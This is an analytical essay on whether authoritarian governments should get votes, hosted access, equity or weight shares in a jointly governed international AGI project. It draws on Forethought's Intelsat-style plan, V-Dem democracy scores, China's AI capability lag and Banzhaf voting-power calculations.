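# Giving authoritarian states shared control over a joint AGI project

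## What shared control means and which states count as authoritarian

Several proposals would have governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a project they jointly fund and oversee, instead of leaving the work to a single country or to private companies. The usual reason is that no one government should control so powerful a technology. But about half of the world's governments are not democracies, and a project that admits some of them gives a say over AGI to rulers their citizens cannot vote out. Whether that spreads power or concentrates it depends a good deal on what the project gives its members.

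*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a detailed design from the research group Forethought, defines AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do, and do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. This definition is stricter than many writers use, and no system had met it by December 2026. Control of such a system matters so much because a government that commands it can replace clerks, engineers and intelligence analysts with it, and so needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

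A joint AGI project is one that several governments both sponsor and oversee. Its most valuable product would be a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the system. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, but copying the resulting weights costs almost nothing.

### Votes, access, shares and copies

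Shared control means votes or vetoes over the decisions that matter most: what the project trains, when it deploys a model, and whether it releases the weights. A state might also get other things from a project, and it can have any one of these, including control, without the others. Arguments about authoritarian members often go wrong by confusing control with the rest.

Forethought's plan separates control from other benefits. Governments that join and invest get votes. Countries that stay outside but agree to stop training frontier models get a share of the profits and can buy access to some of the project's models, but have no influence over its decisions. Companies can buy non-voting equity. Member countries also get the right to buy advanced chips, regardless of how they vote.

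The access in question is hosted, meaning that a government sends requests to a model running on the project's computers and gets back only the answers. The project can log these requests, refuse some of them, and cut the government off. Hosted access is therefore revocable, but it is valuable because a ministry can use the answers for anything the project fails to notice or forbid. Equity instead pays dividends, which a state can spend at home without asking the board.

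Holding the weights gives a government more control than any of these. A government with a complete copy, and the computers to run it, can use the system unobserved, remove its safeguards, and keep it after leaving the project. A decision to release weights is therefore close to irreversible, unlike most board decisions. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. It also proposes fitting the data centers with kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could reach. The plan leaves open whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, a country with a tiny share of the votes could prevent the system from running.

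Conversely, a member may have votes that change nothing. Under the same plan, the United States holds 52 percent of the votes and most decisions need a simple majority, so the other members cannot outvote it on ordinary business. The United States needs their support only for major decisions, which require two-thirds of the votes. A seat on the board is therefore fairly weak evidence of shared control until one knows the voting rule.

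### Which states are authoritarian

An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Much of the research on which countries fit this definition relies on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg. According to the release statement for V-Dem's latest dataset, researchers with in-depth knowledge of a country score several hundred indicators, such as media censorship or election violence, and typically five or more people rate each one. V-Dem then combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1.

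The Electoral Democracy Index matters most here. It covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, freedom of expression and association, and whether elected officials really hold power. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data to sort countries into four types. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracies hold them, but the elections are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. Electoral democracies meet that standard, and liberal democracies also have effective checks on the executive and equality before the law. The 2025 list separates autocracies from democracies at 0.5 on the electoral index, a common cut-off in research.

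Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies (31 liberal, 56 electoral) and 92 autocracies (57 electoral, 35 closed) at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people live in the autocracies. The total includes a few places that are not sovereign states, such as Hong Kong and Zanzibar, so the near-even split is more reliable than the exact margin.

| Country | Electoral Democracy Index, end of 2025 | Type |
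|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.74 | Electoral democracy |
| Malaysia | 0.50 | Electoral democracy (uncertain) |
| Zambia | 0.50 | Electoral autocracy (uncertain) |
| Singapore | 0.43 | Electoral autocracy |
| India | 0.38 | Electoral autocracy |
| Russia | 0.17 | Electoral autocracy |
| Oman | 0.17 | Closed autocracy |
| Bahrain | 0.14 | Closed autocracy |
| Kuwait | 0.14 | Closed autocracy |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.10 | Closed autocracy |
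| China | 0.07 | Closed autocracy |
| Qatar | 0.03 | Closed autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.02 | Closed autocracy |

China and the Gulf monarchies are so far from the line that no plausible measurement error would move them across it. But the electoral index mostly measures how far rulers depend on voters. It is a much poorer guide to how harshly they treat people, which is what one would want to know before giving a government a new surveillance tool. Qatar and Saudi Arabia, for example, have the two lowest electoral scores of all 179 countries, below North Korea at 0.08, yet both rank above North Korea on the Liberal Democracy Index.

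A yes-or-no label can mislead for countries closer to the middle of the scale. Malaysia and Zambia both score 0.50, with the same margin of error, yet Malaysia counts as a democracy and Zambia as an autocracy. A treaty open to "democracies only" would admit Malaysia and bar Zambia over a difference too small for the experts to measure. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries in this grey zone and say the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The label also obscures differences among countries well below the line. India and Saudi Arabia are both classed as autocracies, although India's government faces multiparty elections and the Saudi monarchy does not.

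Countries also become more or less democratic over time. Nord and colleagues count a country as "autocratizing" once its yearly declines on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1. In 2025, 44 countries met that threshold, while 18 were becoming more democratic. The rule is deliberately cautious, and the researchers often date the start of a decline only in hindsight. An AGI project that waited for such a finding before acting against a member would probably act late.

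The most important change is in the United States, where the electoral score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in a single year and the liberal score from 0.75 to 0.57, the largest drops V-Dem recorded anywhere in 2025. The US remains a democracy on this measure, with a likely range of 0.69 to 0.79 on the electoral index. The steepest declines were in civil liberties, freedom of expression and constraints on the executive. The indicators for elections barely changed, and could not have changed much, because V-Dem scores many of them only in election years and the 2025 figure still rests on the 2024 vote. The next release will include the November 2026 midterm elections.

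Backsliding, a member's move away from democracy after it has joined, is a risk even with a joint AGI project's leading member. The United States, which would hold 52 percent of the votes in Forethought's design, is the country whose score has just fallen furthest. A project that admits only democracies can still end up sharing control with an autocracy, and existing organizations give some idea of how often this happens. *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership* (Debre and Sommerer, 2023) traced the members of 73 international organizations up to 2020 using the electoral index. Most organizations had kept both their democratic majorities and their democratic density, meaning how democratic their members are on average. But some European and Latin American organizations that had once consisted entirely of democracies no longer did. The data stop well before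 the American decline, so the finding that most organizations stayed democratic may hold less well now.

### Where authoritarian states stand in AI

China is the only authoritarian state whose developers come close to the leading American ones, and estimates of the gap vary with the test. According to Epoch AI, a research group, every model at the frontier of capability since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never less than four. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, more recently found a smaller gap. On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model with public weights, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier.

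Tests chosen by governments, or focused on hacking, show a wider gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in spring 2026, using tests that included two held-out ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October. In July, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's current model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. A lag of three to eight months seems fair for released models. American companies may be further ahead with models they keep private, as Raschka points out.

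Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, so any government with enough computers can run a system about three months behind the public frontier. Excluding a state from a joint project would therefore deny it the lead and whatever the project built later, but not advanced AI itself. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. They may not stay within a few months of the frontier if a joint project trains on a much larger scale. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project pulls decisively ahead.

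The Gulf monarchies have no frontier model of their own, but they bring money, energy and sites for data centers. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. As part of the plan, the Emirati company G42 was to build a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Hosting computers does not by itself give a state a say over the models on them, though its police could physically get to the machines. Gulf funds also own shares in leading AI companies. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX bought into OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought into Anthropic in 2025. Authoritarian governments therefore already hold minority stakes in frontier AI companies, but these don't give them anything like a vote on what a joint board would decide.

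### Three claims to test

Power can become concentrated among states, when one country dominates the rest, and within a state, when a ruler no longer needs the people's consent. The debate over authoritarian members centers on three claims, which could all be true because they concern different kinds of power.

One argument for including authoritarian governments is that if they have votes, no single state can direct AGI alone. Forethought makes the underlying argument for a coalition of democracies, in which each country insists on checks because it fears domination by the others. Authoritarian governments can have the same fear. China's government presumably has at least as much reason as Canada's to fear American control of AGI. But including these governments dilutes power only if the voting rule lets them block at least some decisions.

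The opposing claim is that including repressive governments empowers them. A ruler who wants to watch and punish a whole population needs police, censors and informers, some of whom may refuse. AGI could do much of their work. For this concern, a vote matters less than hosted access, money, expertise and, above all, the model weights, so it helps to distinguish between them. In principle, a project could let a government vote on whether to deploy a model without letting it use the model at home, although that government might see little reason to join on those terms.

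The remaining claim is that the excluded states would form a rival bloc and build a competing project. Forethought lists the risk of racing or conflict as a drawback of a project without China. How serious a rival would be depends on how quickly it could catch up, and a lag of three to eight months is short compared with the time governments usually take to negotiate a treaty.

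## Proposals for who may join, and the arguments behind them

Few of the main proposals would shut authoritarian states out completely. The rest would give them anything from shares with almost no votes to half of the project.

### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's plan, calls it "Intelsat for AGI" after the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Five of its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are home to essential parts of the chip industry. All nine are democracies, which MacAskill prefers, but he chose them for their secrecy arrangements and their leverage over the chip industry. His plan does not require governments that join later to be democratic.

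Any other government can become a non-founding member by buying equity and accepting the rules. The draft treaty invites China by name, and turning away a willing applicant would take a two-thirds vote, which the founders could just reach with their combined 67 percent. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group only because he presumes that Washington would refuse. As a later member, China could buy votes out of the 23 percent of equity that the plan sets aside for all newcomers, including companies. It would not get a part of the encrypted weights, a kill switch or a project data center, which the plan reserves for founders. Joining would also heavily restrict China's own AI program, the only serious one in an authoritarian state. China would have to stop training frontier models without the project's approval and let inspectors check that its remaining large models were not learning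 to automate AI research.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so by the plan's own logic it belongs among the founders, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. A democracy would thus give up a founder's rights to make room for an autocracy that might still stay out. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a version of the plan with fuller notes, he suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a discount in return for providing chip factories.

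All this is in tension with a companion note published the same day. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends generous benefits for outsiders but is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project. The two positions can be reconciled if China gets too few votes to matter. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests this by describing the core idea as giving countries other than the United States real influence over only a small number of decisions. But so few votes would also do little to check American power, and would give China little reason to join.

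Forethought presents these notes as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that rapid AI progress will be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Tiers, shares and an equal partnership

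*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a paper by European researchers, proposes stricter conditions for joining. It describes a public laboratory for general-purpose AI, named after the particle physics center near Geneva. The countries of the European Union and the wider European Economic Area would found it with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the models that need the tightest security. Partial members would have no votes and would join only less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Both would pay and would have to meet criteria agreed in advance, which "could potentially" include democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. The laboratory could suspend or expel members for misconduct.

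The hedge matters because, without those criteria, a government would only have to be a trusted partner to qualify under the blueprint, and a friendly monarchy could pass. Even with them, an autocracy might qualify for the lower tier, where it would get cloud-run products but no say over the project. If the concern is repression, this arrangement is nearly backwards, because hosted access helps a repressive ministry more than a vote does.

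The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes one or more companies, probably American, whose shares almost anyone in the world could buy. Bostrom would encourage strategic rivals, including their governments, to invest too, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent per country. The company could issue several classes of share with equal claims on profit but one, ten or a thousand votes each, and sell the stronger classes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A rival could then own a large stake but have little control. With these illustrative numbers, a fund with 20 percent of all shares, all of the weakest class, would have a fiftieth of the votes of an investor with 1 percent in the strongest.

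Bostrom's test for stronger votes is how a country behaves on AI, not how it chooses its rulers. The host government would keep the power to block products or halt development, so his model is shared ownership under one country's law more than shared control in the strict sense. Citizens of an autocracy could in principle buy shares, and charities or religious organizations could hold them on behalf of people too poor to invest. No other plan discussed here gives people under authoritarian rule a say independent of their government, though a government that controls its citizens' foreign investments could prevent this.

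In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose making China an equal partner. A leading American lab would merge with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment to the merged lab. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The governments would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a good model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

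Goldstein and Salib reason that if the leader in a race shares its model, the other side catches up at once, and neither gains a decisive military advantage. A promise to share would not be credible, because either government could secretly build a better model and share a worse one. A joint laboratory solves this only as long as it remains the best in the world. Goldstein and Salib don't say what would stop a government from using what its researchers learned there in a secret project.

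The proposal keeps the United States and China from dominating each other but does not limit what either does at home. A Chinese version suited to Chinese politics would presumably censor what the Communist Party censors, and Beijing would have a lot of computing power to run it on. Other countries would get no seat. Of all the plans, this one most clearly spreads power among states while strengthening an authoritarian government's control over its own people.

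A project under the United Nations would have the widest membership, but papers mostly discuss it as a comparison with other proposals. Forethought grants that it would be more legitimate than an American-led coalition and more likely to include China. But it would also involve more concessions to authoritarian countries, Forethought argues, and could deadlock in the Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes. Bostrom doubts that the governments and companies now leading in AI would ever fund such a body, or that it could keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

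### What China says it wants

China's government talks about AI cooperation in different terms. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi (2026) said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He called for open source, an important role for the United Nations and AI that stays under human control, and he opposed overly broad use of national security to justify restrictions. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programs and seminars over five years. He did not mention AGI or propose jointly building a frontier system.

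The institution he was celebrating, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has the most open membership of all. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports that WAICO will accept any state. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement on July 16, and eight more joined soon afterwards. The members include Russia, Iran and Belarus, but also Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, and the borderline cases of Malaysia and Zambia. A council of members will make the decisions. Despite Xi's support for the UN, the body operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026).

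WAICO is not a joint AGI project. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes its purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance. SESEC's list of planned activities includes joint research, training and open-source software, but no frontier model. SESEC also leaves open whether WAICO will be a forum of equals or a channel for Chinese standards. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to approve the agreement, but it was still not fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

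Chinese scholars who write about the United States mostly propose narrower steps. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy propose starting the renewed dialogue between the two governments with misuse by non-state actors, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, went somewhat further in April 2025, calling for trust and cooperation to address "the existential risks of AI". Her call is recorded in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements published by MIRI, an American research institute.

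American interest in cooperation has also stopped well short of a joint laboratory. In May 2026 an OpenAI executive said the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports, but that body would be for oversight. So the Western plans that reserve a place for China offer something Beijing has not visibly asked for. Most of their benefits also depend on a ban on independent frontier training, which fits poorly with Xi's call for open source and his complaint about security restrictions.

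### The argument for democracies only

Forethought's case for keeping control among democracies begins with the prediction that an AGI project's governing board could become something like a world government, even if nobody planned it. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what goals and rules to give it, and the obvious choice is to make the board the final authority, including over later changes to the rules. If AGI then sped up AI research so much that it soon produced superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system.

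Each stage of this could fail. The developers have to be able to align the system. The acceleration has to be fast and sustained, and it has to happen inside the project without much outside help. Other countries also have to miss their chance to respond, for example by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment until they get the weights. Forethought acknowledges these conditions and claims only that the scenario can't be ruled out. It adds that a coalition would be harder for outsiders to check than a single country, because it might contain the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer potential opponents. The membership that protects the founders from one another therefore makes the project more dangerous to everyone else, so it matters who joins.

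Forethought's boldest argument against admitting everyone, even if the scenario is right, is based on the number of people represented. Moving from one dictator to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases that number by eight orders of magnitude. Expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more. The nine proposed founders have roughly 760 million people between them, so the figures are about right.

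Measuring in orders of magnitude treats every tenfold increase in the number of people as equally valuable. In absolute numbers, going from a dictator to the nine founding countries adds about 760 million people, while going from those countries to all of humanity adds more than seven billion. Forethought uses orders of magnitude because it cares about moral diversity, and a second hundred million people probably bring fewer new views than the first. But the number of new views also depends on who is added, and Muslims and Hindus, who make up about two-fifths of humanity, are only small minorities in the founding countries.

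The same arithmetic is a weak argument for a coalition over a purely American project. The United States alone has about 340 million people, or eight and a half orders of magnitude, and the nine founders together reach nearly nine. If only the number of people represented mattered, a purely American project would be almost as good. The calculation is also little help in deciding whether to add authoritarian governments, because the gain depends on how many people those governments represent. China has 1.4 billion people, so its entry would add about half an order of magnitude if its government represented all of them, and next to nothing if it represented only the party leadership.

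What a coalition really adds is insurance against a bad leader. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum copy of the same note with its footnotes, offers a deliberately simple model. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and that *n* countries would have to cooperate to do it. The chance that all of them want to is then

$$P = 0.2^n$$

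With four countries this comes to 0.16 percent. But the formula treats the leaders as independent, and democracies often decline together, as V-Dem's finding that 44 countries were moving towards autocracy in 2025 suggests. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a worldwide authoritarian turn that raises each leader's risk to 60 percent, while the average risk for any one leader stays at 20 percent. The chance for four countries then rises to about 0.75 percent, more than four times as high. That is still far below 20 percent, so the insurance works, though less well than the formula implies.

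The model doesn't capture how an authoritarian member would affect the risk. If one of the four necessary governments is sure to favor autocracy, only the other three might refuse, and the calculated risk rises from 0.16 to 0.8 percent. But a ruler who wants to be a dictator at home has no obvious wish to make a foreign leader dictator of the world. Xi, for example, would be very unlikely to help an American president seize the project. The more plausible danger is that several rulers agree not to interfere in one another's countries and use the project to secure their own power.

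Forethought also relies on a survey in which, it reports, 64 percent of people in 24 countries thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a project. It concludes that giving everyone in the world a vote might raise the risk of authoritarianism.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) appears to use the same spring 2023 survey, and it gives a median of 31 percent across all 24 countries, the same figure that Forethought reports for the likely members alone. The gap probably comes from weighting by population. Support ran from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India, which has more than two-fifths of the combined population of the countries surveyed. India therefore pulls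 a weighted total sharply upwards, while a median counts it the same as Sweden. The higher figure would be fair for a project that gave each person in the world one vote, which hardly anyone proposes.

Approving of a strong leader is also different from wanting one. When Pew Research Center asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, hardly any suggested replacing it; the share reached 1 percent only in Greece, Israel and Spain. The main question was also about people's own countries, and an Indian who would welcome a strong Indian leader may feel differently about a foreign leader with a superintelligence. Pew did not survey China, Russia or any of the Gulf monarchies. The survey is some evidence about what voters might tolerate, but almost none about what happens when an autocratic government gets a seat, because that depends on rulers rather than voters.

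Feasibility is a better argument for a small coalition. Forethought thinks the United States would reject any arrangement that took away much of its power, and that pushing for one could lead the United States to build AGI alone. That seems right for now, but it could change with American politics. It is also more a reason to limit newcomers' votes than to admit only democracies.

### The case for a wider membership

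The nine founders hold less than a tenth of the world's population, which is the obvious objection to the list. MacAskill concedes that the list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. The objection becomes more serious the stronger the argument that the project could become a world government. Few people mind that a handful of countries run a satellite network, but if the project might end up ruling everyone, the people outside it have a strong claim to be heard, including the three-quarters of humanity who live under autocracies.

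It is unclear whether giving authoritarian rulers a seat would satisfy their people's claim to a say in the project. Rulers and their subjects share some interests, such as not being conquered, not being killed by an out-of-control AI system, and having a share of the new wealth. On these matters, an unelected government's delegate may represent its people reasonably well, and excluding that government leaves them worse off. But rulers and their subjects often have opposing interests on surveillance, censorship and the right to organize, and giving the ruler a vote on those matters then works against the people. The interests of people living under autocracies therefore favor giving their governments a say over war, safety and the division of benefits more than over how governments may use AI at home.

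Forethought tries to soften the exclusion by making the first arrangement temporary. The draft treaty calls for permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, so states left out at the start could negotiate to join later. But in the scenario behind the argument, the project they would be negotiating with no longer needs anything from them, so their consent can matter only before AGI exists.

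Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and slow its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with more and more countries that backed it, until its adversaries were better off accepting the same deal than competing. Amodei described an alliance rather than a single joint project, but the nine founding members in Forethought's proposal could follow much the same strategy.

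The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* that nobody knows how to control AGI, and that a coalition racing to build it is likely to succeed before anyone finds out. He argues that both sides would then lose, even if a democracy finished first. He proposes that the United States and China each act out of self-interest to impose binding safety standards on their own companies and develop controllable AI tools instead of AGI.

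Tegmark's argument does not support giving China a vote, because a joint project that rushed to AGI with Beijing on the board would be open to the same objection. But the argument does weaken the case for leaving China out, because Chinese developers are only months behind, and a coalition with a capable rival that close has less room to slow down. Amodei would respond by widening the lead, while Goldstein and Salib would bring the rival in. Which is better depends heavily on how hard AGI is to control. If it is very hard, having every capable developer inside one cautious project matters more than what kind of governments they have. If it is fairly easy, the main danger is how people use AGI, so the character of the governments in charge matters a great deal. Forethought's world-government scenario assumes that alignment is achievable, which helps explain why it leads to a preference for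 democracies.

Some writers doubt that American leadership would be safer even then. The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks how life under AGI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would compare with life under AGI controlled by the US government for a citizen of neither country. That is a fair question, since foreigners can't vote in either country's elections. Secrecy could also weaken Americans' control over their own government's AGI. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. V-Dem's recent scores for the United States add to the worry.

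These doubts don't make the two governments equivalent. American voters and courts can still remove or restrain a president, while Chinese citizens have no comparable power over their leadership. That power also protects foreigners, but only indirectly and for as long as it lasts. The doubts do show that calling a project democratic is not enough to reassure people outside it. They would be safer if some government other than Washington could stop decisions that threaten them. Under Forethought's plan, stopping such decisions depends on eight American allies being willing to vote against the United States. A Chinese delegate would probably be more willing to do so, but might also use the vote to protect the Communist Party.

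## How votes and vetoes spread or concentrate power on a mixed board

A Chinese delegate may be more willing than a Canadian one to vote against the United States, but that matters only if the vote can change a result. That depends on how many votes each member holds, how many votes a decision needs, and which members tend to vote together.

### Votes and voting power

Under weighted voting, members hold unequal numbers of votes, often in proportion to what they pay in. About a fifth of intergovernmental organizations in the decades after the Second World War used it, mostly development banks and commodity bodies, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Powerful states like weighted voting and may not join organizations that lack it. The United States failed to get weighted votes in the International Seabed Authority,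 which regulates deep-sea mining, and never joined.

Fairness is another argument for weighting votes. If every country had one vote, Forethought notes, each of about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought also wants the weights to stay fixed, because if votes followed population, a country could use AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens and take over the board. The drawback is that fixed weights could come to differ greatly from the real distribution of people.

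The voting threshold matters as much as the voting weights. A simple majority is more than half the votes, and a supermajority is anything higher, such as two-thirds. A blocking minority is a group large enough to stop a supermajority decision, which under a two-thirds rule takes just over a third of the votes. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank that China founded, the most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes and two-thirds of the members. China's initial 26.06 percent of the votes was just enough to block these decisions on its own, as the Center for Global Development points out. With a two-thirds threshold, China would have needed allies to block them.

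Some mixed boards deliberately balance a democracy against an autocracy. China, Japan, South Korea and the countries of Southeast Asia run a joint emergency fund for currency crises. *Members and Voting Power* (2026), from AMRO, the office that monitors their economies, lists Japan with 28.41 percent of the votes and China with the same share when Hong Kong's separate votes are included. Neither can outvote the other, but together they hold almost 57 percent, so without the other members' support they could decide any question that needed only a simple majority.

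A member can have votes but no power. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, cites Luxembourg, which in the 1950s had one vote in the council of what became the European Union but could never affect the outcome. The three largest members had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and a decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the other countries' votes in favour totalled 11, which was impossible because they always added up to an even number.

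The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote could matter. One lists every combination of members that would win a vote, and calls a member critical to a combination if it would lose without that member. Member *i*'s index is then

$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the number of winning combinations to which *i* is critical, and the bottom of the fraction adds up the same count for all members. Luxembourg's index was zero.

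Petróczy applies the index to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States has 16.49 percent of the votes. On decisions that need half the votes, the US index is 23.26 percent, because so many winning combinations depend on the United States. Most of the other large members have slightly less power than their share of the votes. On decisions that need 85 percent, the US index falls to 2.91 percent, the same as for Japan, China and Germany.

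The index surely understates the power of the United States, the only country that can block an 85 percent decision by itself. The scores come out equal because the threshold is so high that nearly every large member is critical to nearly every winning combination. The index also treats all combinations as equally likely, even though Canada is more inclined than China to side with the United States. It is more useful for finding members whose votes can never matter than for comparing the power of the others.

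### What China could do with 23 percent

Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the eight founders other than the United States share 15 percent of the equity. Another 10 percent is reserved for countries that refrain from unapproved frontier training and from attacking members. Votes are proportional to equity. With 52 percent, the United States can decide every ordinary vote alone, so its Banzhaf index of voting power on those decisions is 100 percent and everyone else's is zero.

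Ordinary decisions include starting a training run, which is not on the plan's list of major decisions. That list includes deploying a model, releasing its weights, choosing the company that builds it, setting limits on the goals it may have, and amending the treaty. The project must follow a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes have approved, but within that policy the United States can apparently train any model it wants.

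Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Suppose that China buys the whole 23 percent on sale to newcomers, that every share carries a vote, and that the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, at just under 2 percent each. China could not block a decision alone. Even if every country that receives reserved shares voted with China, they would have 33 percent, a third of a percentage point too little to block one. But the founders together hold only 67 percent, so if New Zealand, one of the smaller founders, also sided with China, a decision that the other founders wanted would fail.

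A much bigger problem is that China and the United States would together have 75 percent of the votes. Under the draft treaty at the end of the plan, that would be enough to control every major decision, including whether to deploy a model, release its weights or rewrite the limits on its goals, even if every other government objected. The plan's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, so the United States would have to win over five of its allies however many votes China added. The draft treaty leaves out this requirement, which may be an oversight.

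The founders' rule solves that problem but leaves China's votes with almost no power. This is easiest to see if we leave out the reserved shares and treat the eight smaller founders as one bloc. Without the founders' rule, the winning combinations are the United States with the founders' bloc, the United States with China, and all three together. The United States is critical to all three, while China and the bloc are critical to one each. The Banzhaf index is therefore 60 percent for the United States and 20 percent each for China and the bloc, so China and the bloc have equal power even though China holds 23 percent of the equity and the bloc holds 15. Under the founders' rule, the United States and China can no longer win by themselves. Both remaining combinations would win without China, so its index is zero.

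Treating the smaller founders as separate voters gives the same answer, as long as they hold equal shares and the reserved shares carry no votes. The United States and five other founders then have about 61 of the 90 voting points, just over the 60 needed. The founders' rule already requires those five, so a decision passes if, and only if, it satisfies that rule, however China votes. If the project cost a trillion dollars, China would pay $230 billion for votes that never changed a result, though it would also get a share of the profits. With unequal shares, the five smallest founders might bring too few votes, and China's votes would then sometimes change the result.

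The plan does not make clear whether the reserved shares carry votes. It ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, and many countries in good standing would not be members. Companies that buy equity clearly get no votes. The plan also does not specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity or only of voting shares. The table assumes it means voting shares and ignores the founders' rule.

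| Who holds votes | US share of votes | China's share of votes | Support the US needs for two-thirds without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries with reserved shares, and China | 52.0% | 23.0% | All eight other founders, or three of them and all the reserved votes |
| Founders and China | 57.8% | 25.6% | Five other founders |
| Founders and countries with reserved shares (companies buy the 23%) | 67.5% | None | None |
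| Founders only (companies buy the 23%) | 77.6% | None | None |

If companies rather than governments buy the 23 percent, the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the votes, and the founders' rule is the only check left. This is also true at the start, because the plan sells these shares in stages, so the United States could in principle settle the limits on the AI's goals before any newcomer has a vote. If the reserved shares don't vote, other governments need to buy a little over 11 of the 23 points to bring the American share below two-thirds. France and Brazil could do this as well as China. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to sell votes to more governments, but not to authoritarian ones in particular.

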